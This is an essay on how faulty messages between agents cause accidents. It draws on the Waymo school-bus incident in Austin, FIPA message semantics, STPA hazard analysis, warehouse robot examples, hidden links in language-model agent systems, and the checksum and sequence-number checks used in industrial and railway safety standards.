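# How communication errors between agents cause accidents, and how to design against them

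## How a message between agents can cause an accident

Agents that share a task depend on messages. An agent is anything that senses or receives information, decides and acts, such as a robot, a vehicle, a program, a language-model assistant or a person involved in the work. A message is anything one agent sends to change what another believes or does, such as a data packet, a line of text or the press of a button. Communication errors deserve study apart from broken parts and bad software because they can lead to injury even when every member of a system works as its maker intended. One agent may accept false information from another or follow an instruction that does not fit the situation.

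### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was coming the other way. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) draws on video evidence to describe what followed. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car's software sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the staff who answer such questions for the company's cars. Another car passed. A remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms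 were still out, as did the car behind it, and there was no crash.

These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. The safety engineer Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which means 2027 at the earliest (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). On 9 November 2026, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether an earlier software fix had failed to stop them passing school buses (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

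This exchange illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The car has a *world model*, a stored picture of its surroundings, other agents and its task, which safety engineers also call the process model. The answer "No" was a *report*, a message about how things are that is meant to change what the receiver believes. A *command* tells or permits the receiver to do something. *Authority* is one agent's right to give another agent certain kinds of commands that it must obey. In a large system, engineers have to map which agents have authority over which others. A *communication fault* is anything, from a lost packet to a misread word, that makes the message that arrives, or the receiver's understanding of it, differ from what the sender should have conveyed. By this definition, the "No" was faulty even if the network delivered it perfectly.

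An *accident* is an event that harms somebody or something, and a *hazard* is a system state that leads to an accident if conditions are bad. For example, a car moving past a bus with its stop arms out is a hazard, which would become an accident if a child ran across the road at that moment.

A message can create a hazard in two ways. It can give the receiver a *false belief*, an entry in its world model that does not match the world, and the receiver then acts sensibly on that belief. Or it can be an *unsafe command*, one that leads to a hazard in the situation where the receiver carries it out, even if it was correct when sent. The receiver of an unsafe command may have no errors in its world model.

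In a hypothetical warehouse, a language-model planner commands two robots, A and B, and a map service reports which aisles are clear. The map service reports that aisle 4 is clear when a fallen pallet lies across it. Robot A, whose tall load blocks its forward camera, acts on this false belief and hits the pallet. Elsewhere, the planner gives robot B an unsafe command to reverse out of aisle 7. B has no rear sensor and relies on the planner to track the traffic behind it, so it hits a worker who has walked up in the meantime. A false belief can also lead to an unsafe command. If the false report about aisle 4 goes to the planner, the planner may send B there, and B then carries out an unsafe command even though it received no false information.

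### Inform and request

The distinction between reports and commands comes from the philosophy of language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* credits speech-act theory with showing "the ability of language to do other things than describe reality". The theory separates what an utterance is about, its content, from what the speaker does with it, its force. "Robot B leaves aisle 7" has the same content whether it is a report or a command, but its force differs.

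*Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) explains the difference with a list. A list that inventories a bag is descriptive, so if the two don't match, the list is wrong. A list of what should go into the bag is directive, so the contents have to be changed to match it. A robot can check a report against its own sensors, and a mismatch is evidence of error. It can't check a command this way, because "be at dock 3" isn't supposed to match the world when it arrives. The robot has to check instead whether carrying out the command now would be safe.

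Computer scientists later gave the two kinds of message formal definitions. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body registered in Geneva, published a library of message types for software agents in December 2002. FIPA (2002) defined each type by its feasibility preconditions (FP), which must hold before an agent can plan to send the message, and its rational effect (RE), which is the sender's reason for sending it. For *inform*:

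$$\langle i, \text{inform}(j, \varphi)\rangle$$
$$\text{FP: } B_i\varphi \land \lnot B_i(\mathit{Bif}_j\varphi \lor \mathit{Uif}_j\varphi) \qquad \text{RE: } B_j\varphi$$

And for *request*:

$$\langle i, \text{request}(j, a)\rangle$$
$$\text{FP: } \mathit{FP}(a)[i\backslash j] \land B_i\,\mathit{Agent}(j,a) \land \lnot B_i I_j\,\mathit{Done}(a) \qquad \text{RE: } \mathit{Done}(a)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
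|---|---|
| $i$, $j$ | the sender and the receiver |
| $\varphi$, $a$ | a proposition, an action |
| $\lnot$, $\land$, $\lor$ | not, and, or |
| $B_i\varphi$ | $i$ believes $\varphi$ |
| $U_j\varphi$ | $j$ is uncertain about $\varphi$ but thinks it more likely than not |
| $\mathit{Bif}_j\varphi$ | $j$ believes $\varphi$ or believes $\lnot\varphi$ |
| $\mathit{Uif}_j\varphi$ | $U_j\varphi$ or $U_j\lnot\varphi$ |
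| $I_j$ | $j$ intends to bring about what follows |
| $\mathit{Done}(a)$ | $a$ has just taken place |
| $\mathit{Agent}(j,a)$ | $j$ is the only agent that ever performs $a$ |
| $\mathit{FP}(a)[i\backslash j]$ | those preconditions of $a$ that concern the sender's own mental attitudes |

In words, an agent may inform another of something if it believes it and does not think that the other already has a view on the matter, and it does so in order that the other should believe it. An agent may request an action if its own part of the action's preconditions holds, if it believes the other is the one to perform the action, and if it does not believe that the other already intends to. It does so in order that the action should take place. (An annex to the standard words that last condition more strictly: the sender must positively believe that the receiver does not have the action as a persistent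 goal, meaning a goal it keeps until it thinks the goal achieved or impossible. A sender with no idea of the receiver's plans passes the first version and fails the annex.)

FIPA allowed an agent's goals and intentions to be implicit in the ordinary structure of a simple program, so "believes" and "intends" need not imply anything like a human mind.

The most important omission for safety is that *inform* doesn't require the message to be true, and *request* doesn't generally require the action to be safe. The precondition of *inform* is $B_i\varphi$, meaning that the sender $i$ believes $\varphi$, so a sender who is sincere but wrong satisfies it. If the worker in Michigan honestly thought the signals were off, the "No" was a valid *inform*. A system can therefore follow the standard exactly and still have accidents caused by false messages or unsafe requests.

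The rational effect of a message is only what the sender hopes it will achieve. A receiver of an *inform* may conclude that the sender believes $\varphi$ and wants the receiver to believe it too. Whether the receiver then believes $\varphi$ depends, in FIPA's account, on its trust in the sender's sincerity and reliability. A receiver of a *request* is free to ignore it. Philip Cohen and Raymond Perrault claimed less for a request in their earlier formal treatment, published in 1979. As Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) summarise it for students, the only result is that the hearer knows what the speaker wants. A designer can add a check between an agent receiving a message and believing or obeying it.

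Engineers could easily mistake the *cancel* message in FIPA's library for a command to stop. Formally, it is a report that the sender no longer intends the action to happen. To halt a robot that has already started, the sender must *request* that it stop. If a warehouse planner sent only *cancel* while robot B was reversing, B would be informed that the planner no longer intended the move, but the planner would not have asked B to stop.

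### When a report works as permission

In FIPA's terms, a yes/no question is a request for the receiver to perform one of two acts, informing the sender that $\varphi$ or informing it that $\lnot\varphi$. The car therefore made a request, and the worker responded by informing it. The car then drove, although nobody had told it to.

The missing step must lie in a rule the car already had. Waymo has not published the rule, but it is presumably something like "wait while this may be a school bus with active signals, and otherwise proceed". Let $\varphi$ be "this is a school bus with active signals". The worker sends *inform* with $\lnot\varphi$, the car's software enters $\lnot\varphi$ in its world model, and the car moves because it no longer has a reason to wait. FIPA has a message type for standing orders of this kind, *request-when*, which asks the receiver to act as soon as some condition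 $\psi$ holds. The receiver acts when it believes the condition holds ($B_j\psi$), even if that belief is false.

The wording of the question made matters worse. It asked two things at once, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" could mean that either was false. The prompt did not mention the stop arms. Whatever the worker meant by "No", the car was free to go.

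Millikan proposed that some representations both describe a situation and direct action. She called them "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after Doctor Dolittle's animal that faces both ways. The "No" behaved like one of these, since it described the bus and also served as permission for the car to go.

Waymo would disagree with this description. In *Advice, not control* (2026), the company maintained that remote assistance gives advice which the driving system can use or reject. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, published with other companies' replies (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), Waymo wrote that the onboard system remains the "primary, real-time authority for safe operation". By this account, the worker had no authority over the car. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reported that all seven companies the office had questioned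 promised that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but argued that the Austin case casts doubt on the promise.

That seems right but incomplete. The senator's office also wrote that the car had relied on the wrong answer, and the NTSB has so far published only a sequence of events. Waymo cars had passed school buses before because of a problem in their own software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release from August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, and some cars that had stopped for a bus then computed that they were in its way and moved off. The error in the world model arose inside the car, so it was not a communication fault. Waymo had replaced that software across the fleet by 17 November, eight weeks before the Austin case, but the regulator is now asking whether the remedy was adequate. The simplest explanation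 is still that the wrong answer let the car proceed, though the NTSB may find that something else contributed.

A report needs the same precautions as a command if it alone is enough to start a movement. Other reports also influence what the receiver does, but the receiver weighs them with other evidence. A designer can find the reports that need these precautions by checking what each message allows the receiver to do that it could not do before. For example, a message that allows the receiver to pass a school bus needs them, even if it is worded as a report.

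### Late and missing messages

A correct answer can do harm by arriving late. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote assistance to confirm before they go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo acknowledged in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that a backlog of requests in some cases left cars waiting for answers, which added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed. City officials were asking residents to stay off the roads so that emergency services could get through.

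A delay can also make a message *stale*, meaning that it was true when the sender sent it but is no longer true when the receiver uses it. Waymo gives its median one-way transmission delay as about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. At East Oltorf Street's limit of 35 miles per hour, a car covers about 4 metres in 250 milliseconds. But a person also has to look at the scene and answer, and Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. In five seconds, a car at that speed covers nearly 80 metres, and a bus has ample time to put out its stop arms. The transmission delay may also be longer in one direction than the other. Motional, another company that Markey's office questioned, reported 300 milliseconds from car to operator and 80 back, so most of its transmission delay occurs before the operator sees the scene. Waymo says its car keeps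 checking suggestions against its surroundings, which is the right design provided the car's own sensors can settle the question it sent the operator.

FIPA's standard for *request-when* also sets no limit on how long the receiver may wait between checks of the condition, or how long it may take to act once the condition holds. It advises agents that need such guarantees to negotiate them beforehand.

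A lost message can cause an accident even if every message sent was correct. Suppose the warehouse map service sends a message only when an aisle changes. The pallet falls across aisle 4 and the service sends "blocked", but the radio drops the packet. Robot A's map still shows the aisle as clear, and A cannot detect the error because it also receives nothing when an aisle hasn't changed. A lost command can cause an accident too. If the planner's "stop" fails to reach robot B, B continues to follow its last order, "reverse".

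## Map who reports to whom and who commands whom

Robot B kept reversing because a message on one link never arrived. To protect such links, a designer first needs a list of them, and in all but the smallest systems nobody knows every link. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), created System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for listing the links and working out what can go wrong on each. Older methods mostly look for parts that can break, while STPA also covers accidents in which every part works but the parts interact badly.

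The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps. The analyst names the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, finds the unsafe control actions, and writes the scenarios that could lead to those actions.

### Losses, hazards and the control structure

A loss is anything the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as an injury, a wrecked robot or a missed delivery. The warehouse has at least two hazards that could lead to a loss: a robot coming too close to a person, and a robot coming too close to an obstacle or another robot. A radio failure is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself, and an analyst who starts from causes tends to overlook the less obvious ones. Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping hazards once there are more than about seven to ten. Each hazard can be restated as a rule that the design has to enforce, for example that robots must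 keep a minimum distance from people.

The control structure is a diagram of boxes and arrows. Controllers are drawn above whatever they control, with commands running down and feedback running up. Sideways arrows connect agents that only inform each other. An arrow represents information that can pass, regardless of the medium, so an order that travels through a console, a satellite and two radios is drawn as a single arrow at first. An arrow does not imply that the message will arrive or that the receiver will obey it.

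To find the reports a controller needs, the analyst lists the controller's responsibilities, then the information it needs to meet them, then where that information will come from. In the handbook's main example, an aircraft's brake computer has to pulse the brakes during a skid. To detect the skid, it needs the wheel speeds.

The same exercise shows that a report is missing in the warehouse. The planner has to track the space behind robot B, so it needs people's positions. The robots report their own positions, but nobody reports the positions of workers on foot, as the last row of the table shows.

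| Message | Sender → receiver | Kind | What the receiver assumes | If the message is wrong | If the message is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle status | Map service → robot A | Report | The aisle is still as last reported | A drives into the pallet in aisle 4 | A keeps an old "clear" and cannot tell |
| Aisle status | Map service → planner | Report | The aisle is still as last reported | The planner sends B into a blocked aisle | The planner plans routes on an old map |
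| Go to an aisle | Planner → robots A and B | Command | The planner has checked the route | The robot enters an aisle where it should not be | The robot waits, perhaps in another robot's way |
| Reverse | Planner → robot B | Command | The space behind is empty | B hits the worker | B stays in aisle 7 and blocks it |
| Stop | Planner → robots A and B | Command | No "stop" means carry on | The robot halts for no reason, perhaps at a crossing | The robot continues, even towards a person |
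| Position and progress | Robots A and B → planner | Report | The robot is where it reports and has finished its last order | The planner sends a second robot into an occupied space | The planner cannot tell whether the robot obeyed |
| People on foot | No sender → planner | Report (missing) | No news means nobody is there | Does not apply | The planner orders B to reverse into the worker |

The last column shows why a designer can't treat silence the same way on every link. If B doesn't receive "reverse", it stays still, but if it doesn't receive "stop", it keeps moving. The two commands therefore need different protection even though they use the same radio.

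### Four ways in which a command can be unsafe

For the third step, the analyst takes each command in the diagram and looks for situations in which it would lead to a hazard. STPA's term for a command in such a situation is an *unsafe control action*. There are four ways in which it can arise:

| Way | Example from the warehouse |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The planner does not order B to stop while B is reversing towards a worker |
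| The controller gives the command | The planner orders B to reverse while a worker is standing behind it |
| The controller gives it too early, too late or out of order | The planner orders B to reverse before A has cleared the end of the aisle |
| The controller stops it too soon or applies it too long | The planner keeps B reversing after B has left the aisle, so that B backs into cross traffic |

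The fourth way applies only to commands that last, such as holding down a brake. If the planner sends separate "start" and "stop" messages, the same problem appears as a late "stop". Leveson and Thomas maintain that there is no fifth category. An order with the wrong amount or direction, such as "reverse ten metres" when there are only five metres of space, falls under giving the command.

Each entry has to state the situation in which the command is unsafe, because almost no command is always unsafe. It has to describe the actual situation, not the controller's belief about it. "The planner orders B to reverse while a worker is behind it" is a proper entry, but "the planner orders B to reverse because it thinks the aisle is empty" includes one of several possible causes. The analyst records the entry even if a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may fail.

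### Scenarios and the world model

The fourth step is to identify causes by writing scenarios. Each scenario briefly describes how an unsafe control action could occur or how a safe command could fail to take effect.

In many scenarios, the controller's model of the world differs from reality. Leveson and Thomas give four ways this can happen: the controller receives wrong information, it receives correct information but misreads or ignores it, the information arrives late or never, or the design has no link that could supply it. For example, an aircraft's brake computer may misread the wheel-speed signal, which can drop to zero for a moment while the anti-skid function is working. The computer may then register the aircraft as stopped and fail to brake, although the aircraft is still rolling and no sensor has broken. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) held that such mismatches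 lie behind most accidents in which working components interact badly.

A controller's world model can also become wrong without any incoming message, if the controller assumes that the receiver carried out the last command. For example, if the planner sends "stop" and marks B as stationary without waiting for a position report, it may send a worker into the aisle while B is still moving.

Other scenarios concern the path from controller to machine. The radio may lose the "stop", or deliver it before an older "reverse" that then takes effect, or another controller may override it. Leveson and Thomas warn against reducing these scenarios to a list of single causes, such as "radio loss" or "sensor fault", because a list hides how causes combine. In a useful scenario for aisle 7, the planner orders B to reverse while a worker stands behind it, because the planner's world model shows an empty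 aisle. The model is wrong because the aisle was empty when the robots last passed and nothing reports people on foot.

Some messages are hard to classify as a command or a report, like the "No" that let the Waymo car pass the school bus in Austin. Leveson and Thomas think that misclassifying a message usually matters little. If the analyst draws the "No" as permission, the third step produces the entry "gives permission while the stop arms are out". If the analyst draws it as a report, the same danger should turn up in the fourth step as wrong information. But analysts find the fourth step the hardest to complete, as the convoy study below illustrates. It is therefore safer to draw an ambiguous message as a command, so that it goes through the four-way check.

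### Several controllers

Most systems of agents have more than one controller, which makes it unclear who is responsible for what. Leveson, drawing on the work psychologist Jacques Leplat, distinguishes overlap areas, where two controllers influence the same thing, from boundary areas, where the areas they control meet. Leplat cited a steel-industry study in which 67 per cent of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where activities overlapped, although these were only a small share of all areas.

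In such places each party may assume that another will act. At an iron and steel plant, a signal that showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to repair it. A Milstar military satellite was lost after a typing error in its launch rocket's steering data. Every group involved in testing had thought another group was checking the actual data. In 1994, American fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. One factor was that a surveillance officer believed she had to track aircraft only south of the 36th parallel, while the controller for the area to the north believed she was tracking them there too.

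The ordinary third step can miss this, because each omission looks harmless if somebody else is due to act. Suppose the warehouse gives a supervisor a handheld remote that can also order B to reverse or stop. "The supervisor does not order a stop" is no hazard provided the planner does, and the reverse is also true. The danger lies in the pair. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, therefore extended STPA to *unsafe combinations of control actions*. With $n$ controllers that can each give or withhold $m$ commands, the number of combinations is

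$$2^{nm}$$

The planner and the supervisor have two commands each, which gives $2^4 = 16$ combinations. For example, neither might order a stop, or one might order "reverse" while the other orders "stop". Kopeikin and colleagues add eight possible timings, such as one controller ending its action before the other starts. Three controllers with three commands each would have 512 combinations even without timing, so the researchers wrote an algorithm to keep the number manageable and automate part of the search.

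They also defined nine kinds of interaction for analysts to look for, including shared authority, the transfer of authority and the alignment of the controllers' world models. They sorted 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature and found that systems not yet in service had more complex interactions than those in service, though they did not present the sample as representative. Kopeikin's doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), turned this work into a method called STPA-Teaming, which covers gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. In a case where crewed and uncrewed aircraft worked together, the method revealed causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single case analysed by the method's inventor.

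Kip Johnson had earlier developed another extension at MIT, STPA-Coordination. In this method, the analyst checks nine elements that agents need in order to coordinate, including clear authority, communication, predictability and a common understanding of the situation.

### Convoys, a quarry and drone swarms

*Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis in the Context of Cooperative Driving* (Oscarsson, Stolz-Sundnes and colleagues, 2016) describes how a team at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm used STPA on two vehicles for a driving competition in which cars and trucks exchange messages by radio. One of the tasks was to merge two convoys. The team identified nine control loops and 98 unsafe control actions. In one of these actions, the supervisory software switches on the cruise control that follows other vehicles, but does not specify which one it should follow. This could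 happen if the radio link and the vehicle's own perception failed at the same moment. The team found flaws while still drawing the map of control loops, and changed the design several times. The paper came out before the competition, so it does not report whether the 98 actions included whatever went wrong on the track.

*A State-based Extension to STPA for Safety-Critical System-of-Systems* (Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat, 2019) examines a Swedish research project in which a central server directs eight driverless haulers around a quarry. To take over a hauler by remote control, an operator asks the server, the server tells the hauler to leave the fleet, and the operator then connects to it. Applying STPA to this handover alone produced 15 unsafe control actions. For instance, if the server releases a hauler by mistake, the hauler may be moving with no controller connected to it. A lost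 request is harmless, though, because the hauler stays in the fleet.

The researchers then simulated the handover with a Petri net, a diagram in which markers move from state to state as events occur. In some runs the hauler had a marker in both "automatic" and "remote". A real hauler cannot be in both modes, but the result pointed to a sequence that could happen. The operator hands a hauler back by mistake and immediately asks for it again, while the server's order to return to automatic is still on its way. The hauler may then end up in the wrong mode, even though each order was correct by itself.

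Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to consider delayed and conflicting commands in STPA's fourth step. Baumgart and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that STPA makes such combinations impossible to find, because the analyst examines one command at a time. Still, nothing in the four steps makes an analyst go through the sequences one by one, as a simulation does. Simulation is limited too, because the net was already complicated with a single hauler in it.

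Some findings call only for a better display. *Assessing an automated mining operation with STPA* proposes showing more clearly which mode a machine is in and providing a better view of the site, so that people do not walk up to a drill rig that is running by itself.

Drone operators had a similar difficulty. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment trains operators to manage up to three drones at once. They swap between two roles, a mission operator who assigns tasks and a vehicle operator who looks after launch, landing and batteries. In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) applied STPA-Coordination to their observations of the course. Operators sometimes could not tell whether a colleague's message was an order or a remark between equals, especially while swapping roles, and this delayed tasks. Automatic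 alerts such as "new detection" were useful but sometimes so frequent that operators missed things. The researchers proposed that the interface should show who has command authority. Their detailed analysis rests on training sessions from a single day, so it shows that the confusion occurs but not how often.

### Hidden links between language-model agents

In a system of language-model agents, the obvious links are the messages that agents address to each other. But an arrow in the control structure stands for any path along which information can pass, and these agents have several that are easy to leave off the map:

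- Shared memory is a store of notes that several agents read and write. A note such as "aisle 4 is clear" is a report with no fixed receiver. An agent may read it a day later, with no sign of who wrote it or when.
- Shared files can carry commands. If two agents edit the same route plan and the second saves an old copy over the first one's changes, a command disappears without anybody having cancelled it.
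- Tool results are the text that a program returns when an agent calls it, and they are the agent's feedback about the world. An empty list of obstacles may mean that the aisle is clear or that the search failed.
- Summaries replace the early part of a long exchange when it no longer fits into the model's input. The sender is often the same agent at an earlier time, which is why the link is hard to notice. A summary that leaves out "nobody may use aisle 7 before three o'clock" deletes a standing order.
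- Text that one agent writes for its own use may later reach another agent, which takes it for an instruction. A maintenance agent notes "next: move robot B out of aisle 7" in a log. The planner reads the log and gives the order, although the maintenance agent has no authority over B.

Reports are more easily mistaken for commands in systems of language models than in most machinery. A brake computer receives wheel speeds and pedal signals on separate inputs, whereas a language model receives everything as text, and the same sentence can describe, propose or order. To find the hidden links, the designer can work backwards from each agent, listing everything that can enter its input and everyone and everything able to write each item. Every pair of writer and reader is a link and needs a row in the table, recording whether the writer may give the reader orders.

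### Objections, and the older methods

The most common complaint about STPA is that the result depends on who does it. Oscarsson and colleagues found the first steps well structured, but described the search for causes as brainstorming that ended when nobody could think of any more. They added that other safety analysis methods have drawn the same criticism. Thomas (2025) addresses this in *Developing STPA Scenarios* with a formal procedure for writing scenarios. He reports that it is more rigorous and repeatable and frequently catches previously unknown flaws, but that it has more steps and rules and takes longer to teach. A team without time for the training can at least have two people write scenarios separately and compare them.

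STPA also gives no probabilities, although Baumgart and colleagues note that the safety standards for vehicles and machinery require some rating of each hazard. Leveson and Thomas leave probabilities out deliberately. They argue that failure rates make sense for parts that fail at random, but that software and people don't fail that way, and that projects often dismiss a hazard as very unlikely when a reasonable scenario leads to it. They cite an aircraft battery whose maker expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

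A designer with a limited budget has to decide which link to fix first. Every unsafe control action traces back to a loss, so the designer can rank the actions by how bad the loss would be. This may not separate them much. When the Stockholm team rated its safety rules on the car industry's scale, nearly all received the highest grade. *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2023), a manual from the Finnish research centre VTT, offers optional extensions and covers the Risk Priority Number, a score that usually multiplies ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Another extension, STPA-RAM, uses a database of equipment failures to estimate how often losses will occur. It can work where such records exist, but a newly built language-model planner has none.

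Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is the main alternative for components. The analyst lists every part, the ways it can fail and the effects of each failure. This suits a radio or a motor, but it does not naturally cover an order that is wrong even though it was sent and received perfectly. A separate FMEA of each machine can also miss errors that cause harm only when they reach another machine. Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat point out in *A Process to Support Safety Analysis for a System-of-Systems* that faulty data may not matter to the machine that produces it but can cause an accident once another machine receives it.

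A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) comes closer to STPA. Engineers developed it for chemical plants, where a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" or "late" to each flow. The guide words also work on messages. In *How to Analyze the Safety of Concepts for a System-of-Systems?*, Baumgart and colleagues drew the quarry handover as a sequence of messages, then used FMEA for the machines and HAZOP for the messages. They found that the remote control might connect to the wrong hauler, that two controllers might steer one hauler at once, and that a hauler between controllers might have no working emergency stop. This analysis didn't use STPA, but they had already applied STPA to the same machines and may have known where to look. They also reported that faults that pass through several machines are hard to find this way.

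Leveson and Thomas make a much stronger claim for STPA. They write that in every comparison it found all the scenarios the older methods found, and many others, in less time and for less money. Leveson invented the method, however, and the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the details. The quarry work supports a more modest conclusion, that much of the benefit comes from mapping the links, and that a team with such a map can examine each link using either HAZOP's guide words or STPA's four questions.

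All three methods can produce long lists, which is a fair objection to them. One handover gave 15 entries and a pair of competition vehicles gave 98. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a coarse diagram, in which a whole flight crew or a whole fleet is one box, and adding detail later. This keeps the first round short, but the designer eventually has to add the detail wherever agents share control. If the list is still too long to review, the designer can remove some of the links, which also removes all the faults that could occur on them.

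## List the faults a message can have and the checks that catch them

After removing the links a system can do without, a designer still has to protect the rest, and that requires a list of the faults each one can have. A message can go wrong in delivery, for example when radio noise damages it or a network loses it. It can also arrive exactly as sent and still mislead the receiver. Engineers of factory and railway equipment have a short, agreed list of delivery faults and a simple check for each. Faults of meaning have no agreed list and are harder to check for automatically.

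### Eight delivery faults

The current edition of IEC 61784-3, a widely used standard for safety messages on factory networks, lists eight communication errors (International Electrotechnical Commission, 2024). The draft of the latest edition of EN 50159, the European railway standard, lists seven (*prEN 50159*, 2025). It has no separate entry for wrong addresses, presumably because a message that reaches the wrong receiver looks to that receiver like an extra one. The finished edition has been valid in Estonia since 1 September 2026, according to the national standards body, EVS (2026).

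| Fault | Warehouse example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | "Aisle 4 blocked" arrives as "aisle 6 blocked" | Checksum |
| Repetition | "Reverse two metres" arrives twice, and robot B reverses four | Sequence number |
| Wrong order | "Stop" arrives before an older "reverse" | Sequence number |
| Loss | "Aisle 4 blocked" never arrives | Sequence number and timeout for the receiver, acknowledgement for the sender |
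| Delay | "Aisle 4 clear" arrives after the pallet has fallen | Time stamp or timeout |
| Insertion | An order left over from a test enters the stream of live orders | Sequence number |
| Wrong address | Robot A receives the "reverse" meant for B | Sender and receiver identifiers |
| Masquerade (a message taken for one from another sender) | B reads a diagnostic message as an order from the planner | Identifiers, backed by the checksum and sequence number |

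Most of these pairings follow the OPC Foundation's *Safety measures*, part of a safety specification for OPC UA, a common way for industrial machines to exchange data. *prEN 50159* defines masquerade as deliberate imitation, but an ordinary message can also resemble a safety message by accident. Identifiers help catch accidental resemblance, but a forger can copy them.

A checksum is a short number that the sender calculates from the bits of the message and attaches to it. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the results differ. Most safety protocols use a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which treats the bits as the coefficients of a polynomial, divides it by a fixed polynomial and uses the remainder as the checksum. The receiver misses damage only if the pattern of flipped bits, treated the same way, is a multiple of the fixed polynomial. This happens for about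 one random pattern in $2^r$ with a checksum of $r$ bits.

A checksum can't catch an old message that is sent again, because the message still matches it. Brown (2024), in *Functional Safety and Communications*, warns of "revolving memory failure within switches", a fault in which network equipment can resend stored messages. A sequence number exposes the repeat because it changes predictably from one message to the next. It also exposes a lost message, but only once the next one arrives. If the radio fails just as the planner sends "stop", there is no next message, so the receiver also needs a timeout, a limit on how long it will wait for a message.

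Time stamps work only if the receiver can relate the sender's clock to its own. The OPC Foundation's *Overview of OPC UA Safety* describes a design that needs no synchronised clocks. The receiver sends a new number with each request and runs its own timer until a reply with that number arrives. The timer therefore includes the delay in both directions, which matters on links like Motional's, where one direction is much slower than the other.

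An acknowledgement shows that the message arrived, but not that the receiver understood or obeyed it. If the acknowledgement gets lost, the sender may send the command again, and the receiver then gets it twice. This is safe for a command like "go to the 12-metre mark", but repeating "reverse two metres" could make the receiver reverse four.

### The black channel

Engineers can apply these checks in two ways. In a *white channel*, as Brown explains, everything between the two ends has to meet the safety standards, including the protocol and the network components. In a *black channel*, only the ends have to meet them. The sender adds the sequence number, identifiers and checksum to the data, the network carries the package like any other traffic, and the receiver checks it before using the data. *prEN 50159* describes the network in a black channel as "not trusted, or not fully trusted".

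This approach saves a great deal of work. *Testbed for Functional Safety-Relevant Wireless Communication Based on IO-Link Wireless and 5G* (Doebbert, Beuster and colleagues, 2022) points out that it suits radio especially well, because a radio channel changes from moment to moment and the designer doesn't need to know it in detail. A factory can also replace its switches without proving that the new ones are safe.

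The checks must run as close as possible to the software that uses the message. Suppose robot B's radio module verifies the checksum and then copies the order to the motor controller through faulty memory. The motor controller receives an order that was damaged after it passed the check. *Jiao* (2026) describes a robot platform that avoids this by treating even the shared memory inside one computer as a black channel. Every message between its separated software domains carries a 32-bit checksum, a sequence number and a time stamp.

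A black channel makes most delivery faults detectable, but it can't guarantee that a message arrives. In the OPC Foundation's design, the receiver discards every faulty message and repeats its request. If errors become too frequent, it gives the application fail-safe values instead of real ones.

### How many errors get past the checksum

No checksum catches everything, so a designer has to estimate how many damaged messages the receiver will accept. Suppose the planner sends robot B ten messages a second and the radio corrupts one in 10,000. The number of corrupted messages an hour is

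$$10 \times 3600 \times \frac{1}{10\,000} = 3.6$$

| Checksum | Share of corrupted messages it misses | Accepted in error per hour | On average, one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1 in 65,536 | $5.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 2 years |
| 32 bits | 1 in 4.3 billion | $8.4 \times 10^{-10}$ | 136,000 years |

Whether that is good enough depends on the safety function, the whole chain that prevents a particular hazard, such as stopping B when somebody is behind it. IEC 61508, the general standard for such functions, defines four safety integrity levels (SIL). At SIL 3, a function in continuous use must have fewer than $10^{-7}$ dangerous failures an hour. Communication errors should account for no more than about 1 per cent of that limit, or $10^{-9}$ an hour. The 32-bit checksum just meets this target, while the 16-bit one misses it by a factor of about 55,000.

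The 1 per cent is a recommendation, and sources differ on what it applies to. *Communication PFH* (PS-cE, 2023), an expert's forum answer for users of PROFINET, an industrial network, applies it to each connection. Doebbert and colleagues apply it to all the function's communication added together. If the function needs two connections, one from a sensor to the planner and one from the planner to B, the total is $1.7 \times 10^{-9}$. The function then passes if the 1 per cent applies to each connection, but fails if it applies to the total.

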